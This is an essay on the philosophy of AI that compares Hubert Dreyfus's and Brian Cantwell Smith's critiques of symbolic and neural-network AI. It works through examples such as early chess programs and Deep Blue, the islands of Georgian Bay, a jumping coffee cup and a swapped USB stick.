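# Brian Cantwell Smith and Hubert Dreyfus on what computers cannot do

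## The two critics and the AI they were criticizing

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) and Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) were philosophers who spent much of their careers asking whether the machines that AI researchers build are intelligent in the way people are and, if not, what they lack. Dreyfus thought they lacked skill, the practical familiarity that lets someone with a body and a life to lead see what matters in a situation without working it out from rules. Smith thought they lacked judgment. In his view, computers are superb at calculating, but the world their calculations are about doesn't matter to them.

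Dreyfus and Smith give similar-sounding answers, but they were criticizing different kinds of AI. Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when an AI program was typically a set of rules written by people. Smith published *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* in 2019, when the leading programs were neural networks that had learned from data.

### Dreyfus: an outsider at RAND

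In the early 1960s Dreyfus was an assistant professor at MIT, teaching philosophical theories of knowledge and perception. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's students told him the subject was obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT was about to build a machine that could know and perceive for itself. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. RAND then hired him as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI program, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran.

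Dreyfus wrote his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1964. He concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers could solve certain specific kinds of problem, but had shown nothing about intelligence itself. They protested, but RAND released the report in 1965. The field was very optimistic at the time. Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any task a human can do by 1985, and Minsky predicted in 1967 that the field would achieve its main goals within a generation. Dreyfus later recalled that his MIT colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him.

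Dreyfus's 1972 book expanded the report into a general critique and attacked four assumptions that he thought the field had never examined. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote a preface asking AI researchers to correct Dreyfus where he was wrong instead of shouting at him. Oettinger also found it odd that, in Dreyfus's argument, computers were limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body."

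A second edition followed in 1979, with a new introduction, and MIT Press published the third in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. By then Dreyfus (1992) regarded the matter as more or less closed, and he described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that rule-based AI would fail. The intuition came first, from his reading of the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the arguments changed from edition to edition. In 1972 he stressed that a person's sense of what is relevant depends on being involved in some activity, and in 1979 that common sense is mostly know-how. *Mind Over Machine* (1986), written with Stuart, added an account of how people acquire skills. These changes don't make him wrong, but "Dreyfus's argument" refers to several arguments, and the later ones are generally better. He died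 in 2017, before anyone had built a chatbot of the present kind.

### Smith: an insider who became a philosopher

Smith, unlike Dreyfus, began his career in computing. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, he worked as a programmer at Canada's National Research Council before going to MIT, which Dreyfus had by then left for Berkeley. Patrick Winston, the new head of MIT's AI laboratory, wanted Smith as a graduate student, so he examined him informally on the undergraduate curriculum, and MIT gave Smith a bachelor's degree based on his answers. For his doctorate Smith designed 3-LISP, a version of LISP, then the main programming language of AI research. A program in 3-LISP could examine its own operations and reason about them.

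Smith joined PARC, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, while finishing his dissertation, and rose to Principal Scientist. He was later a professor at Indiana, Duke and Toronto. Over these years, his subject gradually shifted from programming languages to what programs are about, and then to what exists in the world for them to be about.

*On the Origin of Objects* (1996) came out of that drift. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell (2026) describes its question as what must be true of a system for it to "register" an object as an object. Registration is Smith's word for finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. Mitchell, who had known Smith since his PARC years and wrote a book on AI herself, found *Origin* "a bit impenetrable" and only really followed his argument when she read his next book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*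 (MIT Press, October 2019). That book is short, and its first sentence, which Wilson (2019) quotes in full in a review, states the conclusion that neither deep learning nor any other existing or proposed approach "will lead to genuine intelligence."

Smith retired in August 2025 and died that September. His last book, *Computational Reflections*, is a critique of the philosophical foundations of computing. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reported that the book was still forthcoming when colleagues met in his memory in February 2026. MIT Press now lists it among his works.

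### Symbolic AI and second-wave AI

Dreyfus first attacked symbolic AI, which the philosopher John Haugeland called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, and Smith calls first-wave AI. As Brey explains it, symbolic AI treats thinking as information processing, which requires representations, things inside the system that stand for things outside it. These representations are symbols, as arbitrary as the word "dog", which neither looks nor sounds like a dog. The system handles them by formal rules that depend only on a symbol's shape, never on its meaning.

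Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, finished around 1970, shows how well this could work. SHRDLU followed typed English commands to move blocks around on a simulated table. If it was told to pick up a block with something else on top of it, it would first clear the top, because its rules required that. It did this reliably because the table contained only what Winograd had put there and described. The same method could go badly wrong outside such a setting. Elliott Hauser, in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the sort of system that might recommend boiling a patient's infected kidney. Boiling would kill the infection, but the system has no rule about the harm it would do to the patient.

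Second-wave AI is Smith's term for machine learning, above all neural networks. A network that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel as a number. The numbers pass through layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths until a guess comes out. When the guess is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across a very large number of labelled pictures. The designer supplies what Dreyfus describes as "a history of training input-output pairs" instead of rules for, say, recognizing an ear, and whatever the network learns is spread across the strengths of its connections. The language models of 2026 are also neural networks. They learn from text, at first by predicting what comes next.

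The two targets overlap a little. Frank Rosenblatt was already working on networks that learn in the late 1950s, and Dreyfus took an interest when the approach was revived in the 1980s, so his 1992 introduction covers both kinds of AI. But he became known for his argument against rule-based AI.

### "Nothing but reckoning"

Dreyfus thought the idea behind symbolic AI was an old one. He opens his 1972 book with Socrates, who demands from an acquaintance a definition of piety that he can use as a standard for judging any action. In Dreyfus's telling, Plato extended this demand to all knowledge, which meant that a cook who works by taste knows nothing. Aristotle objected that applying a rule to a particular case always takes perception, for which there is no further rule. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes explicitly described thought as calculation. He wrote that reason "is nothing but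 reckoning", by which he meant adding up parts.

Gottfried Leibniz tried to find the parcels that Hobbes said reasoning adds together. He hoped to assign every concept a number, so that people could settle disputes by calculating with pen and ink. He thought even the unwritten skills of the trades could be written down, since practice is "at bottom just another theory", only more complicated. George Boole later supplied an algebra of logic, and Charles Babbage designed a calculating engine. By the middle of the twentieth century, there were machines that followed formal rules without anyone having to interpret them. Dreyfus remarks that these machines were just what Hobbes and Leibniz had ordered.

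Smith's key term, "reckoning", is Hobbes's word, and it keeps the sense of calculation. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes at length a passage in which Smith defines reckoning as what a system does when it manipulates representations without itself understanding what they are about. For example, a pocket calculator can split a restaurant bill, but only the people at the table understand that the figures stand for money. Smith doesn't mean the word as an insult. In the abstract of a talk, *Reckoning and Judgment*, he counts reckoning as one of two kinds of intelligence and applies the term to both waves of AI. He considers reckoning real and powerful, but he drops Hobbes's claim that reason is "nothing but" reckoning.

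That something else is judgment, which Smith defines as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and suited to the situation at hand. Mitchell explains that by "dispassionate" Smith means fair and open-minded, and that he thought judgment requires caring about the world. A system with judgment knows that its picture of the world can be wrong, and corrects the picture when the two disagree. Smith also means judgment in the everyday sense, which people lack when they act without thinking through the consequences.

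Smith means a lot by the word "judgment." Lucy Keer, who writes Drossbucket, says she could never tell whether she was reading a sketch of a specific mechanism or a placeholder for some future theory. Her complaint is fair, since an engineer could test whether a system tells an object from a picture of it but would find it harder to test for wisdom. Hauser worries instead that Smith says too little about the many people who lack judgment. Part of the reply is that Smith meant judgment as a standard for human thinking to aim at, so the existence of bigots and fools doesn't refute him. It does mean that "people have judgment and machines don't" oversimplifies his view.

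Dreyfus had used the same pair of terms. A page before he quotes Hobbes, he writes that for the old dream to succeed, "all appeal to intuition and judgment must be eliminated." This is weak evidence that Smith took his subtitle from Dreyfus, since anyone who starts from Hobbes might choose "judgment" as the contrast. By "judgment" Dreyfus also means something narrower, the ability Aristotle described to see how a rule fits a case. Smith adds a commitment to getting things right and answering for it.

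### The background, and what came through Haugeland

Dreyfus opposed this whole tradition with the ideas of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, above all those in *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger called the basic structure of human existence being-in-the-world. He meant that people are from the start busy with things and with one another, in a world that already makes sense to them, and that observing and theorizing come later. People are not in the world merely as a marble is in a box. His example is a hammer. A carpenter at work experiences the hammer simply as something for driving in the nail, not as an object with a certain weight and a wooden handle. If the hammer turns out to be too heavy, the carpenter notices its heaviness. The carpenter sees it as a plain object with a list of properties only after stepping back further. Dreyfus says that symbolic AI only ever tried to represent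 things in this last way.

The easy, busy way of dealing with things depends on the background, the mostly unstated skills and familiarity against which anything a person does makes sense. Dreyfus's example is walking into an ordinary room. Everyone knows that rooms have floors and ceilings and that walls may have windows, but nobody consults these facts on the way in. People have a feel for rooms from years of crawling and walking around them, so they ignore the dust (unless they are janitors) and the windows (unless it is hot). He contrasts this with the drawing room of a seventeenth-century nobleman. A visitor from the present could have a complete inventory of that room and still not know what to pay attention to or how to behave. He thought a database is in that position everywhere. If he is right, Leibniz was wrong to see practice as a complicated theory that someone has yet to write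 up, because a person already needs the practice to know which parts of a theory apply.

Smith shares some of this. He holds that finding separate objects in the world is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise", which puts engagement before objects much as Heidegger does. He also thinks that phenomenologists such as Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, who describe experience from the inside, see better than analytic philosophers how much of the world escapes clear concepts. But in a passage that Drossbucket quotes, he insists that this richness is a fact about the world and has nothing special to do with human experience. Dreyfus, by contrast, nearly always starts his descriptions from what it is like to be the carpenter, or the person in the room.

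The link between the two men is Haugeland (1945–2010), the philosopher who named GOFAI. Kraatz (2017), in a review of the essay collection *Giving a Damn*, places him in the first generation of Dreyfus's doctoral students, and Dreyfus thanks him in the acknowledgments of the 1972 book. Smith met Haugeland in California while working at PARC, and the University of Toronto calls them lifelong friends and intellectual companions. Smith took from Haugeland the complaint that computers "don't give a damn".

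Smith's vocabulary shows his debt to Haugeland. He writes that a system with judgment is "existentially committed" and "beholden to objects". By Kraatz's account, these are two of Haugeland's central ideas, and existential commitment is his rendering of what Heidegger called authenticity. They also come from a different part of Heidegger than the one Dreyfus emphasized. Dreyfus's commentary, *Being-in-the-World* (1991), covers mainly the first division of *Being and Time*, on everyday dealings with tools and other people. In the opinion of William Blattner, a fellow Heidegger scholar, Haugeland's breakthrough was to see that those dealings depend on what Heidegger goes on to call guilt and conscience, which is roughly a person's having to answer for how they live. So Dreyfus seems to have built his critique on what Heidegger says about skill, while Smith got from Haugeland a reading of Heidegger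 centered on responsibility.

It is harder to establish what Smith thought of Dreyfus's work. Dreyfus died two years before *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* came out, so he never replied to it. Mitchell, Hauser and Wilson all quote from the book, but none of them quotes anything in it about Dreyfus. The comparison therefore relies on reading the two men's work side by side and testing both against the same cases.

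## Chess and a map of islands: why explicit rules were not enough

Chess was an early test for symbolic AI and looked like a fair one, since its pieces, squares and legal moves are all explicit. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus thought good players do more than follow rules, and he found his evidence in AI researchers' own records of people playing.

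### Counting out and zeroing in

In a transcript that Newell and Simon published, a chess player thinking aloud starts by noticing that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended. He then works through the possibilities: if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus calls this "counting out" and agrees that computers can do it, but he is interested in how the player found the rook. The player "zeroed in" on it, in Dreyfus's phrase, and started counting out only once he knew where to look. He doesn't report going over the board piece by piece to find it.

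Dreyfus compares this to looking at a familiar house. To someone who knows the house, the front looks thicker than a facade, even if they aren't thinking about the rooms behind it. Similarly, a strong chess player sees one part of the board as weak or promising because of pieces elsewhere that he hasn't stopped to consider. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found a result consistent with this when he showed players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters did so perfectly and weaker players did worse, as if the grandmasters saw a few large patterns where the others saw separate pieces.

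MacHack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, once spent fifteen minutes examining 26,000 alternatives for a difficult tournament move. A person considers 100, perhaps 200. Dreyfus admits that MacHack's move was excellent, but a person would not have found it that way. One objection is that people also run through thousands of moves, but unconsciously. Dreyfus asks why a player would then switch to slow, conscious counting on reaching the rook, when the fast method was working so well. This is a good question, but he grants that it isn't a proof, and it leaves open whether the brain recognizes positions by some other process that a machine could copy.

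### Search, shortcuts and rules of thumb

In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) reconstruct Dreyfus's pessimism about chess as an argument by elimination. A computer might search every line of play to the end of the game, use a mathematical shortcut that makes searching unnecessary, or follow rules of thumb about which moves deserve a search. Dreyfus thought none of these would produce master-level play.

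The game of nim shows what a shortcut looks like. Players take turns removing matches from piles, as many as they like but from only one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 there are only 120 possible positions, so a computer could easily check them all. Nimrod, a computer that played nim at the 1951 Festival of Britain, didn't need to. It used the binary form of each number and, in effect, checked whether each column held an odd or even number of 1s:

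| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | even | odd | even |

Counting an odd column as 1 and an even column as 0 gives 010, which is binary for 2. The winning move makes every column even. Reducing the pile of 3 to 1 does this, because 1, 4 and 5 are 001, 100 and 101. The opponent then has to change one pile, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. An empty table also has every column even, so the opponent is eventually left facing it. Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that this method always works.

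Nobody had anything like that for chess, and searching every possible game was hopeless. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a move and a reply allow roughly 900 possibilities, and forty such pairs allow around 10^118. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10^120 possible games, and that a machine checking a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years.

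That left rules of thumb, or heuristics, which Shannon recommended. His program would discard pointless moves and look further ahead along the forceful ones. But as Shannon said, a rule such as "don't give up a queen for a pawn" holds only "other things being equal", and a master sometimes wins by breaking it. Newell once suggested that the machine should occasionally look at queen sacrifices at random. Dreyfus replied that it should look at them in positions that warrant one, which the rule can't identify. He thought experts could never supply the missing rules, however long researchers interviewed them, because their skill doesn't consist of rules.

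Martin and Williams point out that this was meant to diagnose why early programs had stalled, not to prove that later ones would. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that merely cataloguing AI's failures "does not prove the impossibility of intelligent machines."

### What Dreyfus said about chess, and the game he lost

In his 1965 RAND report, Dreyfus wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. Chess is clearly such a problem, so the report does not support the popular story, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett told on the BBC in 2017, that Dreyfus declared computers would never play good chess. *Newsweek* claimed in 1997 that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams traced that claim to the same report, where Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw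 and Simon's program in October 1960. The day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Dreyfus went on television with Dennett and correctly said he had granted from the beginning that a computer could in principle play good chess.

Although Dreyfus never made the claim in the story, he did make a prediction that covered chess, and it was wrong. In 1965 he listed chess among the "uncomputable games" and wrote that significant developments in that whole area "must await computers of an entirely different sort." Deep Blue was a digital computer, the sort he already had in mind.

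Dreyfus had an early warning in 1967, when he lost to the chess program MacHack in a game arranged by Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT. Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur". A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside his remark that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He protested, with some justice, that he had been describing the programs of 1965. Papert (1968) took great pleasure in the result in a memo written the following January, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He put it under the heading "Nor Can Dreyfus", directly after the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess".

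The memo is rude throughout, but it contains two serious objections. Papert mainly complained that whenever Dreyfus saw one method fail, he concluded that no method could succeed. Papert's best example was checkers. Dreyfus put checkers on the programmable side of his line and chess on the other, yet nobody could search checkers to the end either. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computing had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He assumed about seven legal moves per position in checkers and thirty in chess, so looking six moves ahead means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. That is a big difference, but a faster machine can make up for it.

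Papert also objected to arguing from experience, because an engineer can't learn how a machine must play chess from how it feels to play it. This means Dreyfus's description of human players can't support a forecast about machines, at least for a task like chess, where only winning counts. The objection doesn't affect the description itself, which MacHack's search through 26,000 alternatives if anything supports.

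### Four assumptions

Dreyfus wanted to know why AI researchers stayed so confident when, as he saw it, their programs kept stalling. In the 1972 book he put it down to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
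- The epistemological assumption is that people can formalize all knowledge, by stating whatever they understand as logical relations.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts "each logically independent of all the others."

He thought the last was the deepest. If what a rule applies to always depends on the situation, the program needs a second rule to interpret the situation, a third to apply the second, and so on. The regress stops only if some facts about the world need no interpreting.

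Dreyfus doubted that it does, even for a chair. Recognizing something as a chair involves understanding how it relates to human activity, including the shape of people's bodies, the custom of having furniture and the fact that people get tired. None of these is an isolated fact either. He made a similar point about "being at home", which John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had treated as a physical state that a program could record. Someone can be at home while in the backyard, or be inside a house they own without being at home because they haven't moved in yet.

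Minsky was less worried. He estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organized, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He added that anyone unconvinced could multiply the figures by ten.

### Counting the islands in Georgian Bay

Smith's main example is Georgian Bay, in Ontario, which is full of islands. On a map, each island has an outline, so a reader can count them. An aerial photograph of the same bay also shows the rock under the water, which rises, breaks the surface in places and sinks again. It's hard to say where one island stops and the next begins. A rock that the waves wash over might or might not count, and two humps on the same shoal could be one island or two. In a passage that Drossbucket quotes, Smith says such questions are unlikely to have "a determinate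 answer". He dislikes the usual philosophical label for them, "vague", because the difficulty comes from the amount of detail.

Whoever drew the map still had to settle on a number, and doing so was an act of registration in Smith's sense. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that how people register the world depends partly on their interests, culture, communities and projects. A camper might count only the rocks with room for a tent, while a ship's captain would want to know about every rock that could puncture the hull. Smith isn't saying that people make islands up, since a camper's interests can't turn open water into a place to pitch a tent.

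In symbolic AI, the programmer supplied a symbol for each object, such as an island on a map, and the program reasoned about the symbols. The programmer had already done the hard part, which was picking out the islands from the rock and water. That is why Smith calls objects an achievement of intelligence. A theory of intelligence that starts with objects already given leaves out most of what it was supposed to explain.

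Medical records present the same problem. Paul Taylor, who works on medical computing, describes in the London Review of Books a standard terminology for computerized patient records that classes arteries as soft tissue. That seems reasonable if soft tissue means anything that isn't bone. It follows that an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, is a soft-tissue disorder. The logic is valid, but the result is odd, because a doctor who asks for a list of soft-tissue disorders is probably thinking of sprains. Taylor argues that agreeing on the words doesn't help when there isn't always a well-defined concept for a word to name. People manage because they know their categories are imperfect.

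Taylor also describes the most determined attempt to write everything down, the Cyc project, which began in 1984 and aimed to put common sense into a form that computers could use. To record that Martin Luther burned a papal bull, for example, its designers had to separate the social event, which his followers attended, from the combustion event, which destroyed both a document and, in a sense, the pope's authority. After more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held over 24 million facts, more than twice Minsky's highest figure, but the hoped-for breakthrough in understanding hadn't come. Minsky did say the facts had to be "properly organized", so one project can't refute the whole approach, but Cyc suggests that computers lacked something other than facts.

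Neural networks did better, which Smith attributes to how they reach their answers. A symbolic program typically drew long chains of inference from a few closely connected facts, while a network takes only a few steps but draws on a huge number of details, each only weakly related to the answer. Schrier points out in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021) that no single pixel in a cat photograph has any obvious connection with cats. A network starts from the equivalent of the photograph of the bay, and it can keep detail that a label leaves out. In Smith's example, a system reading a chest X-ray could report lung cancer and also capture the tumor's density and shape, which might affect the choice of drug.

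Smith concludes from this that the world is too rich for neat symbols. That may be true, but the success of neural networks is only moderate evidence for it. Taylor mentions two more ordinary causes of that success, the enormous growth in digital data and the collapse in the price of computing power. Smith, like Dreyfus before him, infers a deep truth from the track record of a young technology, and Papert's complaint about doing this applies to both of them.

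### How close the two diagnoses are

Smith says that symbolic AI assumed a world of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations" ("mesoscale" means middle-sized, like cups and chairs). Dreyfus had made nearly the same charge 47 years earlier, when he said that it assumed a world of independent facts. Both men also appeal to a background that people can't state in full. For Dreyfus, it includes the master's sense of when to ignore a rule. Smith gives the example of childcare, which people entrust to adults because no list of instructions covers everything that could matter. A child left in charge might protest after some catastrophe, "But I did everything you said!"

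Smith and Dreyfus reach this conclusion for different reasons, and Smith's explanation doesn't fit Dreyfus's example, chess, very well. Chess is one of the few domains that really does consist of discrete, well-defined objects. If fuzzy objects were the whole problem, symbolic AI should have done well at chess, and eventually it did. To explain its early failures there, we need either Dreyfus's account or Papert's claim that the computers were too slow.

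Dreyfus's diagnosis fits the islands better. Like Smith, he would say that the number of islands depends on what someone is doing in the bay. But Dreyfus accepted that treating the world as a set of independent elements works for physics, at least to a first approximation, and he objected only to treating the human world that way. Smith's islands are rock and water, and he thinks any system that assumed tidy objects would fail on them, whether or not it resembled a person. Papert's objection about introspection therefore doesn't apply to Smith, because his example doesn't depend on how it feels to look at islands.

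Another difference is that Smith's version has aged better. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer must receive its data as discrete elements, and concluded that it must treat the world as a collection of discrete facts. A digital photograph shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Each pixel is discrete, but it isn't a fact about an island, and a network can work from millions of pixels without anyone first specifying what the objects are. Smith's complaint is only about assuming the objects in advance, so he can admit that neural networks made progress. Dreyfus's 1972 argument, taken literally, would rule out any program on a digital computer, including one that learns.

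### The option Dreyfus left out

Martin and Williams draw attention to the 700,000 grandmaster games in Deep Blue's memory, though people usually describe its victory as brute force. When a position came up, the machine checked whether it had occurred in any of those games. If so, it used a formula to score each move by how often players had made it, how strong they were, how the games had ended and whether commentators had marked the move as notable. Moves that scored well got a bonus. Sometimes Deep Blue played the proven move without searching.

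The machine followed explicit rules, but it applied them to a record of what grandmasters had done, exceptions included. Nobody had asked them to put their know-how into words. This method is neither exhaustive search nor a shortcut of the kind that solves nim, and Martin and Williams argue that it isn't a heuristic in Shannon's sense either. Dreyfus had argued that experts can't turn their skill into rules. He may well have been right, but he overlooked the evidence of that skill in every game they play.

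This account of why Kasparov lost probably gives too much weight to the stored games. They help only while the position has been reached before, and most games move beyond such positions after the opening. From then on, Deep Blue depended on examining up to 200 million positions a second and rating them by criteria its engineers had built in. Dreyfus had considered and rejected this option, search guided by heuristics, but mediocre heuristics were good enough at that speed. A machine also doesn't need human games. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

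Still, the gap in Dreyfus's argument is real, and it matters more for language than for chess. Martin and Williams even call Deep Blue's collection an early "large language model" written in chess notation. The comparison is a stretch, because Deep Blue looked up exact positions, whereas a language model often produces sentences that nobody has written before. But the source of the skill is similar. A language model learns from text written by people who use words competently, and it picks up a good deal of that competence without anyone stating the rules. Martin and Williams therefore prefer to see ChatGPT as one component of an "extended-mind cyborg", a partnership in which people supply the text and the prompts.

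Mitchell makes a similar point, drawing on Smith. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she writes that language models are handed the world "on a silver platter", as text that people have written. Somebody had to decide what counts as an island before anyone could write that Georgian Bay is full of them. A model trained only on text learns from thousands of such decisions but never has to make one by observing the rock and water.

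## A coffee cup and a USB stick: what it takes to think about the world

Someone counting the islands in Georgian Bay can get the number wrong, and can find out by rowing over to look. Smith and Dreyfus both thought that computers lack this kind of involvement with the world, and that more information wouldn't supply it. This is their closest point of agreement, but they describe the involvement itself quite differently.

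### The cup that jumped

In Scientific American, Smith imagines that the cup of coffee in front of him seems to leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that what he had been drinking wasn't coffee. Cups don't jump by themselves, so he would take what he saw as evidence of a mistake and try to find it.

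A simple program attached to a camera would just record that the cup was now two inches higher. Smith thinks he differs from the program in several ways, and that judgment requires all of them. He is thinking about the cup itself, not only the image from his eyes. He can tell how things look from how they are, and when the two conflict, he defers to the world instead of defending his picture of it. He also questions his own concepts. If the cup kept jumping after he had ruled out blinks, bumps and earthquakes, he would have to ask whether his whole way of registering cups and desks needed replacing. Finally, he has something at stake, because he can get hurt if he is wrong about the world.

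Mitchell quotes a further condition from Smith's book, that nobody can take an object to be an object without also taking themselves to be a knower. The cup shows why Smith might think so, because "I must have blinked" works as an explanation only for someone who knows that they are looking and that they have eyelids.

An engineer could object that none of this is hard to program. Suppose the chance of a cup leaping by itself is one in a trillion, the chance of someone jostling the desk is one in a thousand (both numbers are invented), and either would produce the same image. Then the jostle is a billion times more likely, and a program that compares the two will reject the leap, as Smith does.

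That's correct, but somebody had to give the program its list of possible explanations. Smith's list runs from eyelids to geology, and he could extend it. He answers the engineer that "there is no total world model", so a system with judgment has to be able to doubt whichever model it is using. This is a reasonable reply, but in making it he concedes that rejecting the impossible is easy compared with knowing where else to look.

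### Giving a damn

Haugeland's complaint that computers don't "give a damn" was originally about language. He thought that understanding what people say requires caring about oneself and the world. Crane (2020) titled his Times Literary Supplement review of Smith's book *Computers don't give a damn*. Smith's version of the complaint, which Mitchell quotes, is that computers represent the world "in ways that matter to us, not to them". If a car's navigation system plots a route off the end of a pier, the mistake matters only to the driver.

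Schrier explains the phrase as having "skin in the game", and gives the example of a system that labels a collection of pixels as a cat. A person might refuse to apply the label because the cat would then become dinner, even knowing that refusing would upset their host or leave the host hungry. Schrier concludes that what AI lacks may be a body to suffer the consequences, rather than enough brains to make the decision.

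Smith sounds a lot like Dreyfus here, but he must mean more than having something to lose. A mouse's life is constantly at stake, and he wouldn't credit it with judgment. Among people, a personal stake often makes judgment worse, which is why courts don't let judges hear cases about their own money. Smith requires what he calls "dispassionate passion", which means caring about getting it right, whoever benefits. He therefore rejects the usual division between reason as calculation and emotion as caring. On his view, someone who doesn't care whether a conclusion is true isn't reasoning properly.

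### The wrong stick

Smith uses the example of a USB stick to ask what makes a thought be about one particular thing. Someone clicks a button telling a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer starts copying, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the file goes onto that one. In the passage, which Drossbucket quotes, Smith says the computer not only fails to notice the swap but also can't distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that happens to fit it at that moment.

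Having the computer check the stick's serial number would not be enough, because the trickster could copy that too. "The stick with this number" would then be one more description that fits the wrong object.

A person might not notice the swap either, since two sticks of the same make look alike. But if someone tells her, she understands at once that her file is on a stranger's stick, that her own stick is in a stranger's pocket, and that she had better get both back. She can think about the stick in the pocket even though she can't see or touch it.

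Smith aimed this argument at what he calls the 4E movement, for "embodied, embedded, extended, enacted". Its researchers, whom he places between the two waves of AI, looked for intelligence in a system's direct interaction with its surroundings. Smith thought this was important but insufficient. A computer that is powering a USB stick and writing to it is in very close contact with the stick, but that contact can be identical whether the stick is the right one or the wrong one. Which stick is right depends on facts such as who bought it or which one the user meant, and these don't affect the signals passing through the connector.

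To reach absent objects, Smith says, a system needs representation. It needs something inside it that stands for the absent stick and would be wrong if applied to the stick in the slot. Representations do this, he says, "via a vast network of social practices", which for a USB stick would include owning, lending and labelling. A representation has to be separate enough from its object to remain when the object is gone, but still connected to it. Smith calls this the "middle distance".

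The argument works against anyone who thinks contact is enough. It is weaker against computers, which are full of representations of absent things. A library's database, for example, keeps track of a book that someone borrowed in March. To exclude the database, Smith has to add that its records are about the book only because librarians use them that way, and that the database itself has no commitment to representing the book correctly. So the USB example isn't enough without his argument about giving a damn.

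### A mouthful of milk

Dreyfus gives an example similar to the coffee cup in his 1972 book. Someone reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes like neither, and they want to spit it out. If the idea of milk comes to them fast enough, they recover and can then tell whether it is fresh or sour, skimmed or buttermilk. They try "milk" rather than "gasoline" because they are at a meal, which already limits what the drink could be.

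In both stories an expectation fails, but Smith's coffee drinker then reasons about it. He knows cups can't jump, so he goes through the alternatives. Dreyfus's milk drinker has no time to reason. Their body was set for water, and they recover before they could have listed any hypotheses. Dreyfus says that trying out a series of hypotheses against fixed data is the best a computer could do. The coffee drinker comes uncomfortably close to doing this, although he is also willing to doubt the data.

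Dreyfus wrote three chapters on what he thought AI had left out: the body, the situation and human needs. The milk appears in the first. By the body he mostly means skill. A blind man using a cane notices the curb rather than the cane's weight or the pressure on his palm, just as Heidegger's carpenter doesn't notice the hammer. Dreyfus thinks perception in general works like this. People recognize an object by whether they are coping with it, not by checking it against a list of features, and what counts as coping depends on what they are trying to do.

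In his chapter on the situation, Dreyfus borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A man betting on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and bets against what past results suggest. Nobody would have listed under "horse racing" the fact that people do badly after a bereavement. Taylor says a program that retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses would end up sorting through facts about centaurs. The bettor simply notices what matters, because he wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain for something and have it go wrong. If Dreyfus and Taylor are right, this also explains how Smith would know where to look when the cup jumps.

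The third chapter is about where such concerns come from. Dreyfus thought human needs don't come as a table of goals and priorities, which is how a programmer might represent them. When a man falls in love, for example, he comes to need one particular woman. He had no need of her before they met, so no list of his needs could have included her, yet afterwards he feels that she was what he lacked all along. Herbert Simon and Walter Reitman had suggested programs in which "emotions" could interrupt work on a problem. Dreyfus replied that concerns guide thinking the whole time, which is also Smith's view. Dreyfus wrote about being "gripped by one's commitments" years before his student Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn.

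Dreyfus made the point more bluntly in a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, answering the philosopher Bernard Williams's review of his book. He compared Winograd's working blocks program with Eugene Charniak's failed attempt at MIT to write a program that could understand one episode of a children's story. Stories involve owning, giving and wanting. Dreyfus wrote that a computer with no concept of these would be "even less intelligent than a calculating idiot", however well it answered questions about blocks.

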